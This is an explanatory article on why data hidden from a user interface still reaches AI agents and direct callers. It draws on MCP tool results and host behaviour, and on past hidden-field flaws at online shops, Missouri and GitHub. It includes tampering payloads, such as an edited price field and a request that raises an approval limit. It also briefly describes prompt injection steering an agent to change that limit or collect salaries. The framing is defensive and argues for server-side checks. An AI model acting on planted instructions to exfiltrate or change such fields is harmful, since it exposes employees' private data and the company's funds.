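# Why fields hidden from the user interface are not protected from AI agents or attackers

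## What is a hidden field, and who can still see it?

A hidden field is a piece of data that a program stores or sends but does not show on the screen. For instance, a company's staff directory may store everyone's name, job title and salary, while the page employees open shows only the name and title. Developers often hide fields, mostly for sensible reasons, but data left off the page may still be accessible.

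Language models can now reach the same data through tools. A *tool* is a function that a developer describes to a model, which can then request that software run it. An *agent* is a language model that chooses and issues tool calls over several steps to complete a task. An agent that works through tools reads whatever the tool returns, not the page. It is a mistake to treat a field as secret because some part of the software does not show it if the program that holds the data still lets the wrong callers read or change it.

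The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from late November 2024, is one open standard for connecting models to tools. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, though that figure includes automated rebuilds and is not a number of users. The standard defines the messages that pass between two programs, the host and the server. The *host* is the application that runs the model, forwards its tool calls and decides what part of each result the model sees. The MCP documentation gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example. The *server* is the program that holds the data and executes the tool call. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it. This principle protects the user's conversation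 from the server, but it does not protect the server's data from the host.

### One question to a staff directory

A hypothetical company has a staff directory that shows each employee's name, job title and office on screen. The record behind the screen also holds the employee's salary, national ID number, manager's notes and approval limit, which is the largest purchase the employee may sign for alone. The database stores salary in whole thousands of pounds, from 0 to 255, a range that fits in one byte.

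The company has given its AI assistant three tools. `get_employee` returns one employee's record. `find_employees` lists every employee who matches a set of filters, which can use any stored field, including salary. `update_profile` changes a record. Employees use it through a small form to correct their office, but the tool also accepts a new approval limit because the finance department's form uses it too.

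A server describes each tool with a name, a text description and a *schema*, the machine-readable list of the parameters the tool accepts and, sometimes, of the fields it returns. The usual format is JSON, plain text made of named values. The definition of `get_employee` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_employee",
  "description": "Look up one member of staff.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
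    "properties": {
      "employee": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Full name or staff number"
      }
    },
    "required": ["employee"]
  }
}
```

And this is the data that comes back:

```json
{
  "name": "Maureen Tait",
  "job_title": "Purchasing clerk",
  "office": "Leeds",
  "salary": 31,
  "national_id": "QQ123456C",
  "manager_notes": "Has asked about part-time hours.",
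  "approval_limit": 2000
}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling* divides a tool call into five steps, and Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, a security article from the software company Elastic, into ten. For the directory, seven will do:

1. The host asks the server what tools it has, and the server returns its three definitions.
2. An employee types a question: which office is Maureen Tait in? The host sends the question to the model together with the definitions.
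3. The model produces a structured request, consisting of the name `get_employee` and the argument "Maureen Tait". It runs nothing itself.
4. The host forwards the request to the server. Some hosts ask the user for permission first.
5. The server looks up the record and returns it.
6. The host adds the result to what the model can read, and calls the model again.
7. The model answers that Maureen Tait works in the Leeds office.

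The text that the model can read at a given moment is its *context*. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes tool definitions and tool results in the context, along with the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. After step 6, the employee who asked has seen only one sentence with the word "Leeds" in it, but the context may well contain Maureen Tait's salary and her manager's notes, depending on which parts of the result the host passes on. They normally stay there while the conversation continues.

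None of those steps involves the page. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema the developer wrote and the result the developer's code returned. Neither includes the decision to show three columns on the directory page.

### Four audiences

A field may be visible to the user looking at the screen, the interface's own code, the model, or anyone who can send the server a request. Hiding it from one of these does not necessarily hide it from the others.

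The interface's code, which usually runs in the user's browser, receives data and draws the screen from it. It often receives more data than it displays. In *Security problem about column*, a thread on Google Cloud's community forum, a developer describes hiding a column from particular users of an app made with AppSheet, a service for building apps without writing code. The column disappeared from the screen, but the developer found the hidden value in Chrome's developer tools, which list the data that a page receives. Another member replied that once a row passes the app's filter, a savvy user can read every column in it, however the developer configures the app. This is one person's report about one product, but readers can repeat the check on their own software in about a minute.

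The model often reads text that the user never sees. Beretta and colleagues point out that tool descriptions go to the model, while many applications hide them from the user by default. The interface can also have access to tools and data that the model doesn't see. MCP Apps, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, lets a server supply an interactive panel that the host displays inside the chat. According to the protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, a tool is visible to both the model and the panel by default, but a developer can limit it to either one. A tool limited to the panel is an *app-only tool*. The host leaves it out of the model's list, but the panel's code can still call it. A developer can also send a *UI-only field*, a value meant for the panel's code but not for the user or, in some designs, the model.

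ChatGPT developers could mark a tool "private", which hid it from the model but didn't specify whether the interface could use it. OpenAI deprecated the label in July 2026 because it could leave the intended audience unclear, according to the company's *Plugin UI changelog*. The replacement requires developers to specify whether a tool is for the model, the app, or both.

Neither the old label nor the new one covers direct requests. The Model Context Protocol project explains that, since the July 2026 revision, a tool call needs no opening handshake. A single web request carries the tool's name, its arguments and the protocol version, and any program that can reach the server and present the required credentials can send one. Developers do this routinely. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells them to call every tool, with valid and invalid inputs, from a testing program called MCP Inspector,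 without using a model or a product screen. An employee with an ordinary login and a short script may be able to do the same, so "anyone who can send a request" may include ordinary employees as well as hackers.

Such a caller can call an app-only tool like any other tool. *MCP Apps*, the Model Context Protocol's guide to the extension for Ruby, leaves the panel's isolation and the user's consent to the host. A server "only ever receives ordinary" requests to read a resource or call a tool, so the form of a request does not show whether the panel, the model or a script produced it.

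Blocking direct callers does not hide the field from the model either. Suppose the company moves its directory server to a private network that outsiders cannot reach. The host is on that network, so its lookups still send the salary to the model.

The table assumes that the server puts the salary in every record and that the host passes the whole record to the model except where noted.

| Measure | User's screen | Interface's code | Model | Direct caller |
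|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page does not draw the salary | Hidden | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| The host withholds the salary from the model | Depends on the page | Readable | Hidden | Readable |
| A private network keeps outsiders away | Depends on the page | Readable | Readable | Readable for insiders |
| The server omits the salary for anyone without the right to it | Hidden from them | Hidden from them | Hidden when it acts for them | Hidden from them |

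### Display settings and access rules

Only the last row of the table describes an access rule for the salary. A *display setting* determines what one program displays or passes along. An *access rule* makes the server check who is asking and refuse any data that caller may not have, whichever program sent the request. When the server checks each field separately, this is called *field-level authorization*.

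Makers of business software distinguished between hiding a field and restricting access to it well before they had to consider AI agents. Salesforce's *Introducing Field-Level Security* explains that page layouts control only what appears on the pages where users view or edit a record, while field-level security also covers lists, reports and search results. Salesforce advises using field-level security to make sure that a user cannot reach a field. It gives the example of salary, which a payroll manager will probably want to restrict to selected employees. If a layout and a security setting disagree, the stricter one applies. Microsoft's *Column-level security to control access* describes a similarly broad rule for Dataverse, the database service behind many of its business applications. The rule applies across the organisation to requests from browsers, phones and custom code.

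The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls. It leaves the specific rules, such as who may read a salary, to whoever builds the server. The standard also lets a server vary its list of tools according to the caller's permissions, but this controls access to whole tools, not individual fields. A clerk who needs `get_employee` to find a colleague's office gets the tool, and the tool returns the full record unless someone has written a rule restricting its fields. OpenAI tells developers to treat data that the host hides from the model as hidden from the model, "not as a substitute for authorization or secure storage", and never to rely on the model to decide whether a user has access.

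So far the trouble has been with reading. The approval limit is a different case, since it may do no harm at all if Maureen Tait's colleagues know that she can sign for £2,000. The harm comes if she, or an agent acting for her, can set the figure. The form on her screen has one box, for the office. This request, cut down to its essentials, has something else in it:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
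  "params": {
    "name": "update_profile",
    "arguments": {
      "employee": "Maureen Tait",
      "office": "York",
      "approval_limit": 90000
    }
  }
}
```

If the server applies every argument it recognises, the request that changed a purchasing clerk's office has also given her the power to spend £90,000. She could send that request herself, or her agent could send it by mistake or because an attacker planted instructions in something the agent read. Removing the approval limit from every result would not prevent any of this, because writing a new value does not require reading the old one. Making the field read-only would prevent it, but would leave the field as readable as before. Each field therefore needs separate rules for who may read it and who may set it. For this reason, Salesforce's field-level security has separate permissions for seeing and editing a value.

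App-only tools can write data too. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* gives the example of `update-quantity`, which changes the number of items in a shopping cart when the user presses a button in the panel. Keeping this tool off the model's list is reasonable, because the worst likely outcome of a stray call is too many items in the cart. A developer who used the same pattern for approval limits, believing that it blocked unauthorized calls, would have a much more serious bug.

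### Good reasons to hide a field

Hiding fields is still reasonable. Most users of a directory want to know where someone sits, and a page with three columns would serve them better than one with seven.

Models benefit as well, because they read text in *tokens*, chunks that are often a word or part of one, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens in the context grows. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* compares two results from a tool that searches workplace chat. The detailed version, which includes internal identifiers, takes 206 tokens, while the concise version, which omits them, takes 72. The article also argues that a tool that searches an address book for one contact is better than one that lists them all, because an agent that reads every contact wastes its limited context on people it was not looking for.

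Unnecessary parameters can also be clutter. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. For example, if the user has just picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should have no order number parameter, because the code can supply the number. MCP's designers similarly justify app-only tools by saying that refresh buttons and page-turning controls would only clutter the agent's context.

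These arguments are about clarity and cost, and they hold whether or not a field is sensitive. Returning fewer fields sometimes protects the sensitive ones too. If the server cuts every `get_employee` result down to name, job title and office, that tool stops returning salaries, though `find_employees` can still filter by them. But Anthropic also suggests adding a parameter that lets the agent choose between "concise" and "detailed" results from the same tool. This is convenient for chat identifiers, but it wouldn't protect salaries in the staff directory, because an agent could get the salary left out of the concise result by asking for the detailed one.

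## Why did hiding fields fail before there were AI agents?

Online shops were making this mistake with prices by the late 1990s. A web page is a text file in a language called HTML, and HTML lets a developer put a *hidden field* in a form. The browser does not draw the field, but it sends the value back to the server along with whatever the customer typed. This is a convenient place to keep something the server will need again in a moment, such as the product number. Many shops kept the price there too:

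```html
<input type="hidden" name="price" value="575">
```

The customer's computer holds the whole form, including its hidden fields, so the customer can edit it. ISS X-Force's *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications* (2000), an alert from a security company's research team, describes how customers could use this to change prices. The customer edits the price in a local copy of the page, opens the copy in a browser and submits it. The shop's software adds the item to the cart at the new price and stores that price in its database or emails it on the invoice. The team found eleven shopping cart programs that allowed this. Hidden discount fields had the same problem. If a shop charged cards immediately, its staff might have no chance to check the price first.

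Some programs tried to check where the form had come from by reading the referrer, a header in which browsers usually name the previous page. The programs that ISS X-Force tested accepted orders when the header was missing, and Internet Explorer 5 left it out when the form came from the customer's own hard drive. Requiring the header would have made tampering harder but not impossible, because the customer's computer also writes the header.

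Lincoln Stein had described a better remedy in the magazine *Web Techniques* in September 1998. The server combines the form's data with a secret key, computes a short fingerprint of the result, and repeats the calculation when the form comes back. A customer who changes the price cannot produce a matching fingerprint without the key. A shop could also ignore the submitted price and use the one in its own database.

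Eight of the eleven vendors had changed their software by the time the alert came out, but the flaw persisted elsewhere. eWEEK's *E-Commerce Insecurity* (2001) reports an estimate that a third of shopping cart programs were vulnerable, but the estimate came from the head of a company selling a $15,000 product to block the attack. *Well known flaw in web cart software remains wide open*, by the pseudonymous researcher whitehat2004 (2002), puts the figure at about half of the hand-coded carts tested, without saying how many were tested. Both figures are weak evidence. More usefully, the 2002 advisory reports that several vendors had protected the price but still trusted the rest of the form, including the shipping charge, so a customer who submitted a shipping charge of minus $40 got $40 off.

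### Two names for the flaw

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue of software flaws called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The price trick falls under *CWE-472*, which covers web applications that fail to check inputs their developers wrongly assume nobody can change. These inputs include hidden form fields, cookies and web addresses. In one of the entry's examples, a program takes an account number from a hidden field and loads that account without checking the number. Even if customers already know their own account numbers, this is dangerous because they can load someone else's account by changing the number.

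MITRE's *CWE-602* is broader. It applies when a server relies on the *client*, the program the user runs, to enforce a protection that the server needs. Its example is a server with an `AUTH` command, which checks a password, and a `CHANGE-ADDRESS` command, which changes a user's address. The official client sends the second command only if the first succeeds, but the server does not check that `AUTH` succeeded. An attacker can remove the `AUTH` step from the client and change anyone's address.

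A tool server that relies on the host to keep an app-only tool away from unauthorized callers has the same weakness.

MITRE advises developers to repeat every client-side check on the server, but says the client-side checks still have some use. They give users quick feedback on mistakes and can help expose an attack, because input that the official client would have rejected may mean someone has tampered with the client. Developers still leave out the server-side checks. GCVE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 285 reports under CWE-602. One from October 2026 concerns RUGGEDCOM CROSSBOW, an industrial product that let a user with minimal privileges schedule unauthorized operations on devices.

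### Missouri: a number anyone could read

In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a developer at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, was collecting data on teachers' certifications from a public website of Missouri's education department, where visitors could look up a teacher's qualifications. The page did not display Social Security numbers, but when Renaud examined its source code to work out how to collect the data, he found the label "Educator SSN" above a nine-digit number. In an interview recorded in the Missouri State Highway Patrol's *Incident Report* (2021), Renaud guessed that the database used the number to identify each teacher.

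The number was in the page's *view state*, a block of data that travels to the browser and back so that the server can pick up where it left off after each click. The view state was written in Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. For example, the ID number QQ123456C from the staff directory becomes UVExMjM0NTZD. Although this looks scrambled, any decoder can reverse it because Base64 has no key. *Encryption* makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. The same page also carried encrypted data about other teachers in the district.

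To read the number, a visitor had to press Ctrl+U, copy the view state and paste it into a decoder. Mallory McGowin, the department's head of communications, followed Renaud's emailed instructions and told the Highway Patrol that the process was not difficult. The decoder was the first one Google listed.

The page had been online since 2011, and McGowin said the database held about 576,000 teachers. Regular security scans had found no problem, and officials who reviewed 90 days of network traffic saw nothing abnormal. The traffic records are weak evidence that nobody else had looked, since reading a page's source can leave much the same trace as reading the page. McGowin did not know whose numbers people might have seen over the decade.

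The department took the search tool down about an hour and a half after Renaud's first email. The state then accused Renaud of hacking. The Missouri Office of Administration's *State of Missouri Addresses Data Vulnerability* (2021) describes "a hacker" who decoded the source code through a "multi-step process". Governor Mike Parson announced a criminal investigation the next day and said the incident could cost taxpayers as much as $50 million. St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri's governor vows to prosecute a reporter who told the state* (2021) reports that Parson argued this was a hack because Renaud had no authorization to access or decode the data. The newspaper's lawyer replied that there had been no breach of any firewall or security.

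Parson's argument relied on treating the layout of a page as an access rule, but the server had no such rule and sent the number to anyone who looked up a teacher. State officials also stressed that the page exposed only one teacher at a time. That would have slowed a person using a mouse, but a short program can request one page after another. According to Krebs on Security (2022), the FBI told state officials that there had been no network intrusion, and prosecutors decided not to bring charges. The education commissioner had by then apologised to teachers. The Missouri Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *State of Missouri Offers Credit and Identity Theft Monitoring to Educators* (2021) reports that about 620,000 past and present educators were eligible for monitoring, at a cost of about $800,000.

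### GitHub: a field that was not on the form

The best-known case of someone writing to a hidden field happened on 4 March 2012 at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Users can upload a cryptographic public key, which lets whoever holds the matching private key make changes from their account. The upload form had fields for a title and the key, but not for the account, because people normally add keys to their own.

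Egor Homakov, a programmer, added one line to a copy of the form. *Hacking Rails (and GitHub)* (2012), a blog post published the next day, reproduces it:

```html
<input type="hidden" name="public_key[user_id]" value="4223" />
```

The number 4223 identified the account of Ruby on Rails, a popular open-source toolkit for building websites, which GitHub used. GitHub's server copied the submitted values, including the owner's number, into the new record. Homakov's key now gave access to the Rails account, and he used it to add a file to the Rails project.

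Programmers call this flaw *mass assignment*, after the Rails feature that made it possible. The feature fills in a database record from all the submitted values at once, so the developer doesn't have to write a line of code for each field. Unless the developer listed which fields users could set, a user could set any of them.

GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation* (2012) attributes the incident to a failure to check incoming form parameters. GitHub released a fix 64 minutes after the exploit and found that Homakov had compromised three accounts, two of them apparently as tests. It suspended Homakov, then reinstated him after finding no malicious intent. Homakov had raised the general problem with the Rails project three days earlier, as GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012) confirms, but the project dismissed his report.

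Rails left fields unprotected by default, and this had caught out even a software company. Its defenders were right that developers could already protect their fields with a line of code. *Hacking Rails (and GitHub)* concedes that a toolkit cannot prevent every mistake, but argues that Rails encouraged insecurity.

### One missing check

An *API*, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a program accepts from other programs. The non-profit OWASP's 2019 list of common API security risks had separate categories for reading hidden fields ("excessive data exposure") and writing to them ("mass assignment").

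Excessive data exposure often begins when developers want to write general-purpose code. Traceable's *Excessive Data Exposure* quotes an OWASP passage describing how developers expose every field of an object, without considering how sensitive each one is, and leave the client to filter them. An attacker who calls the API directly then receives the fields that the screen would have left out. *API 03:2019 — Excessive data exposure*, a summary of the category, recommends that developers decide exactly what each response may contain, including error messages.

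OWASP merged the two categories into "broken object property level authorization" in 2023. Both result from a failure to check authorization for individual properties, according to the release notes quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*. *Broken Object Property Level Authorization* explains that an API has this flaw if it reveals a sensitive property that the user should not read, or lets the user change one that they should not change. The merger makes sense because the two problems share a cause, but developers still need separate rules for reading and writing.

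### Layout and security in business software

Salesforce tells customers to use field-level security when they need to restrict access. However, Salesforce's *Tips & Hints for Page Layouts and Field-Level Security* says that some editions, such as Personal and Group, lack this feature, and tells customers using them to restrict access with page layouts instead. In these editions, a layout also controls which fields appear in lists and reports. An administrator who moves to an edition with field-level security could therefore keep using page layouts to restrict access, even though that no longer works.

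Field-level security also has gaps. Salesforce's *Field-Level Security* warns that a formula field can be visible even if it draws on fields the user cannot see. For example, a visible bonus that is always a tenth of salary would reveal the salary. Cloud Coach's *Manage Project Security with Page Layouts and Field-Level Security*, a software vendor's guide, notes that users can search on a protected value. The results omit the value but include the matching records, so users may be able to work it out.

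ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work, makes a similar distinction. Its *UI policies* can hide a field or make it read-only on a form, but ServiceNow describes them as useful for suggestions and recommends data policies and business rules for enforcement. Scripts attached to a UI policy run on the user's device, and a ServiceNow textbook from the publisher Packt warns that users can override anything there. For fields that must stay secure, the textbook recommends access control rules, which require a user to satisfy one rule for the field and another for the table that contains it.

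### What an agent changes

The Missouri numbers stayed unnoticed for ten years partly because finding them took some curiosity about source code. Asking about Maureen Tait's office took no technical skill, yet it put her salary in the model's context in readable form, unless the host withheld part of the result. The employee who asked may not want to know her salary, but if they do, they can ask the model for it.

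Agents also have an easier time finding fields to change. `user_id` was not on GitHub's form, so Homakov had to know or guess that the server would accept it. In the directory, the schema of `update_profile` lists `approval_limit` next to `office`, and the model receives that schema before it makes a call. The model might fill in `approval_limit` simply because it is listed. That would make MITRE's warning sign less reliable, because an unexpected value that would suggest tampering if it came from a web form could be an agent's honest mistake.

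A third party can now influence the request as well. Websites already had a version of this problem, in which a malicious page made a visitor's browser submit a form to another site. GitHub's form carried a token that was almost certainly there to prevent this. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in something the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. If the planted text causes the assistant to raise Maureen Tait's approval limit, the request comes from the company's own host, through the proper tool and with a real employee's login, so a token that proves where a request came from would not stop it.

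The missing check still belongs on the server. Missouri's server did not check whether a visitor was allowed to see a teacher's Social Security number, and GitHub's did not check whether Homakov was allowed to add a key to someone else's account. If the directory server blocks clerks from seeing other people's salaries, a clerk's agent cannot get them either, even after reading a malicious email. The check protects less when the agent uses the payroll manager's login. That login has access to every salary, so an attacker who steers the agent can have it retrieve them all without breaking any access rule.

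## Which parts of a tool definition and its result reach the model?

The host puts at least some of each tool's definition into the model's context, so the model has information about the staff directory before anyone asks it a question. Besides the name, description and input schema, a definition under the Model Context Protocol can have a display title, icons, labels about the tool's behaviour, and an *output schema* describing the data the tool returns.

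### What a definition discloses

The definition of `find_employees` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "find_employees",
  "description": "List staff who match all the filters.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "office": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["Leeds", "York", "Cardiff"]
      },
      "salary_at_least": {
        "type": "integer",
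        "minimum": 0,
        "maximum": 255,
        "description": "Thousands of pounds"
      },
      "approval_limit": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Pounds. Over 10000 skips the second signature."
      },
      "max_results": {
        "type": "integer",
        "default": 200
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A reader learns from this definition that the directory stores salaries, in whole thousands up to 255, and that callers can filter by them, even though nobody's salary appears in it. The `enum` line, which lists the allowed values, includes an office in Cardiff that the company may not have announced yet. An attacker learns from the description of `approval_limit` that it is worth impersonating someone with a limit above £10,000. The default for `max_results` suggests that one call can return 200 people.

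Tool definitions usually disclose less than results do, because most describe the structure of the data rather than its contents. Lists of allowed values are the main exception. A developer who generates these lists from a live database table can end up sending the model the names of clients or unreleased products with every conversation. OpenAI tells developers to keep secrets and sensitive data out of both tool metadata and results.

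Deleting `approval_limit` from a schema would keep the model from reading about it there, but the server might still accept it, just as GitHub's server accepted a `user_id` that was missing from the form.

Output schemas can disclose hidden fields too. One for `get_employee` would probably list `salary` and `manager_notes`, revealing those fields to a model that received the schema, even before a call. Whether the model receives it depends on the host. OpenAI's *Reference* recommends output schemas partly so that the model can reason about its next calls. Jim Beno (2026) noted in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, that the AI code editor gave the model input schemas but no output schemas.

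According to OpenAI, ChatGPT also reads a server's `instructions`, which give general guidance on using the server's tools together. A remark there about payroll procedures would reach the model even if no tool definition mentioned them.

A server can return a shorter tool list to callers with fewer permissions, but copies of a longer list may still reach them. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), since July 2026 each list must specify how long a program may keep it and whether a shared cache may store it. If the directory server offers extra tools to the finance department, it should mark that department's list as private. Otherwise a shared cache could return the same definitions to a clerk.

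### The call

Programs other than the server may see a call's arguments. If the tool has an interactive panel, the host must also send the panel the complete arguments. A server can ask the host to copy chosen arguments into the headers of its web request, so that network equipment can route the request without reading its body. That equipment can then read the copied values, so the Model Context Protocol advises developers not to mark passwords, access tokens or personal data for copying. In the directory, that would rule out an employee's name.

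Error messages can also give the model information. Hosts should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its mistake and try again. Suppose an agent sets an approval limit of £900,000 and the server replies that the maximum for a purchasing clerk is £25,000. That reply gives the model a rule that the schema left out. This is useful unless the user isn't allowed to know the rule, in which case the error message has leaked it.

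### Three places for data in a result

A tool result can carry data in `content`, `structuredContent` and `_meta`. The `content` field holds text, images and similar items. The `structuredContent` field holds a JSON value that programs can process, and `_meta` holds additional metadata. A developer building a profile card for the directory might divide Maureen Tait's record like this:

```json
{
  "content": [
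    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Showing the profile of Maureen Tait, Leeds."
    }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "name": "Maureen Tait",
    "job_title": "Purchasing clerk",
    "office": "Leeds",
    "salary": 31
  },
  "_meta": {
    "manager_notes": "Has asked about part-time hours."
  }
}
```

The developer presumably intends the model to read one sentence and the panel to draw the card from the rest. There are good reasons for this. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project launched MCP Apps in January, it gave the example of a database query that returns hundreds of rows. A model can summarise the rows, but users often want to sort them, filter them or open one record. The panel therefore needs all the data, while the model may need only a line or two.

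The core standard makes this division harder to maintain. It recommends that a server returning `structuredContent` also put the same JSON into `content` as text, for compatibility with older hosts. A server that follows this recommendation sends the salary in both fields.

Developers may not realise they are doing this. Ola Hungerford, the sponsor of a recent Model Context Protocol proposal on schemas, compared the official software kits in *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*. The Go kit copies the structured data into `content` when the developer leaves that field unset. The Python kit produces a text copy with different spacing, and the TypeScript kit makes no copy. So rewriting a tool in another programming language could start putting salaries in the text.

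Many servers don't divide their results, because they use only `content`. The server-side survey lists servers from Stripe and Cloudflare that convert the underlying JSON to text and send that. A host that forwards only `content` would give the model everything these tools return.

### What the host must do with panels and tools

Most of the rules about who receives what are in the specification for MCP Apps, which became stable on 26 January 2026. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) proposed it in November 2025, and the Model Context Protocol's index now lists the proposal as final. A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is a numbered proposal to change the standard.

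The `visibility` setting in a tool's definition lists "model", "app" or both. A refresh button for the directory's panel might use this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "refresh_profile",
  "description": "Reload the profile card.",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object" },
  "_meta": {
    "ui": {
      "resourceUri": "ui://directory/profile",
      "visibility": ["app"]
    }
  }
}
```

The server still sends this definition to the host, which must leave it out of the model's tool list. The host must also reject a panel's calls to any tool whose visibility does not include "app". It must also stop one server's panel from calling another server's app-only tools.

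The rule about rejecting calls covers only calls from panels. The model is not supposed to be able to call an app-only tool, but the visibility rules contain no instruction to reject the call if it does. This could matter if the model learned the tool's name from somewhere other than the tool list, such as an attacker's email. A careful host would check the tool's visibility again when the call arrives.

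The panel is a small web page written by whoever runs the server. The host must also run it in a sandbox, a restricted frame that separates it from the rest of the application. The host must block the panel from contacting any outside address unless the server has declared which ones the panel needs. After a call, the host must send the panel the whole result, including `content`, `structuredContent` and `_meta`.

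These are sensible protections, and a panel that could send data anywhere would be much more dangerous. However, they all depend on the host.

### The documents disagree about `structuredContent`

Salomon and colleagues describe `content` as text for the model, `structuredContent` as "not added to model context", and `_meta` as "not intended for model context". A developer reading this would reasonably put the salary in `structuredContent`, expecting it to reach the panel but not the model.

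OpenAI says that in ChatGPT, the model and the panel can both access `content` and `structuredContent`, and only `_meta` is hidden from the model. It advises developers to keep the fields in `structuredContent` concise because "the model reads them verbatim".

OpenAI's behaviour may not break the specification. The visibility rules use MUST, but the description of `structuredContent` is listed under "Best Practices", and the core standard does not settle which field a host should give the model. Still, developers deciding where to put sensitive data, such as a salary, are unlikely to pay much attention to that heading.

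The guidance for MCP Apps has also changed. In one draft of the Model Context Protocol's developer guide, a table lists "No" for whether the model sees `structuredContent`. In a later Model Context Protocol draft, the answer is "Only when `content` is empty", with a warning that some hosts include more of the result than the specification requires. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises that the model "may or may not see it". This is the safest description of the three, but it doesn't tell developers how to keep a field such as a salary private.

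Other developers have built on the stricter version. The documentation for *McpServer.Tool.CallResult* in HTTP MCP Server, a server library, describes structured content as excluded from the model's context, without mentioning that this depends on the host. Agno, a toolkit for building agents, instead gives the model the structured data as the tool's output.

A proposal called SEP-2200 would have settled the question. It recommended that hosts give the model `content`, and use `structuredContent` instead only if `content` was empty. According to Beno, the protocol's core maintainers deferred it in May 2026. It is not among the changes in the current revision of the standard, dated 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's index of proposals does not list it. The revision's only change to `structuredContent` was to allow any JSON value, including a plain list or number.

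### What hosts do in practice

The documents disagree, so the best evidence is the hosts' own code. *Structured Content vs Content* (Hungerford, 2026) surveys the code that open-source hosts use to handle tool results. The survey, last updated on 4 June 2026, has 19 entries from 18 projects. Microsoft's Agent Framework appears twice because its Python and .NET versions behave differently.

Ten entries, including Gemini CLI, Cline and Zed, forward only `content`. Four, including Visual Studio Code and OpenAI's Codex, use `structuredContent` when it is present and drop the text. Four others forward both fields. The last, Hermes Agent, forwards both when both contain data and only `structuredContent` when `content` is empty.

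Whether Maureen Tait's salary reaches the model depends on how the server fills in the result. The table's columns differ in what the server puts in `content`, while `structuredContent` always holds the full record.

| What the host forwards | Entries | `content` holds a copy of the record | `content` holds one sentence without the salary | `content` is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `content` only | 10 | Model gets the salary | Model does not get the salary | Model usually gets nothing |
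| `structuredContent` if present | 4 | Model gets the salary | Model gets the salary | Model gets the salary |
| Both | 4 | Model gets the salary twice | Model gets the salary | Model gets the salary |
| Both, or `structuredContent` if `content` is empty | 1 | Model gets the salary twice | Model gets the salary | Model gets the salary |

If the server follows the core standard's recommendation and copies the record into `content`, the salary reaches the model in all 19 entries. Replacing the copy with a short sentence keeps the salary from the model in ten entries but makes no difference in the other nine. Leaving `content` empty is worse, because nine entries still forward the salary and in most of the others the model gets no answer. Gemini CLI is an exception among the ten because it fills in missing `content` from `structuredContent`, so its model could get the salary even though the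 host forwards only `content`.

The survey gives good evidence of how each program handled results in the version Hungerford read. It does not show what proportion of users are affected, because little-used projects count the same as popular ones. Some of the code will have changed since June. The survey also omits closed-source products, because outsiders cannot check how they convert a result.

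Several hosts also have more than one route for sending tool results to the model. In ordinary conversation, Goose forwards only `content`. In its code mode, where results go to a program instead of directly into the conversation, it uses `structuredContent` when it is available. Visual Studio Code usually drops `content` when structured data is available, but a separate route forwards both. A developer who tests only one route could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

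The survey does not trace what happens to `_meta`, but it describes Google's agent toolkit for Python as converting the entire result without treating any field specially, and OpenCode as doing much the same. Unless something removes `_meta` first, these hosts would probably pass it to the model too, and the manager's notes in the example would be no safer than the salary.

### Testing closed hosts

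Developers have to test closed products from the outside. Beno wrote a small server that puts a different random code in `content` and in `structuredContent`, then asked the model to repeat every code it could see. If the model repeats a code, it must have received it, but a missing code is weaker evidence that it didn't, since the model might have ignored it.

Beno ran the test on Cursor five times, using three models and two versions of the tool, and restarted the program during testing. The models repeated the code from `content` whenever there was one, but never the code from `structuredContent`. When only `structuredContent` held data, the model received an empty result. The results were so consistent that the models are unlikely to have received the `structuredContent` codes and ignored them, and Cursor's staff confirmed that the model receives the text.

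Claude Code, the Claude desktop app and the ChatGPT desktop app, by contrast, all gave the model `structuredContent`, and preferred it to `content` when both held data. The ChatGPT app was running Codex, so its behavior matches what Hungerford found by reading Codex's code. A developer on OpenAI's forum had reported the same preference in *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed to the model*, after several tests with values the model could not guess.

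In these hosts, a carefully written sentence in `content` might not reach the model at all, while the salary beside it would.

In Beno's test, the user could also read values that were hidden from the model. When Cursor's model received nothing, the expanded record of the tool call on screen still showed the full structured data. Someone who used the screen to judge what the model had received would have overestimated it, whereas in the staff directory they would underestimate it.

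### When `_meta` does not arrive

`_meta` is the obvious place for data that the panel needs and the model should not read, but it works only if the host delivers it to the panel. In April 2026 or soon after, a developer reported in the Cursor forum thread *MCP Apps: Cursor strips _meta* that Cursor was removing `_meta` from results before passing them to the panel. Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code delivered the same data correctly. A Cursor staff member reproduced the fault.

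Removing `_meta` exposes nothing by itself, but the panel still needs its data, so developers may move it into `content` or `structuredContent`. Those fields reach the panel, but a host may also give them to the model. The developer who reported the fault was building a panel for Sanity, a content management company. Moving the panel's data into `structuredContent` had confused models in several other hosts and made their answers worse, so the developer had no safe place to put it.

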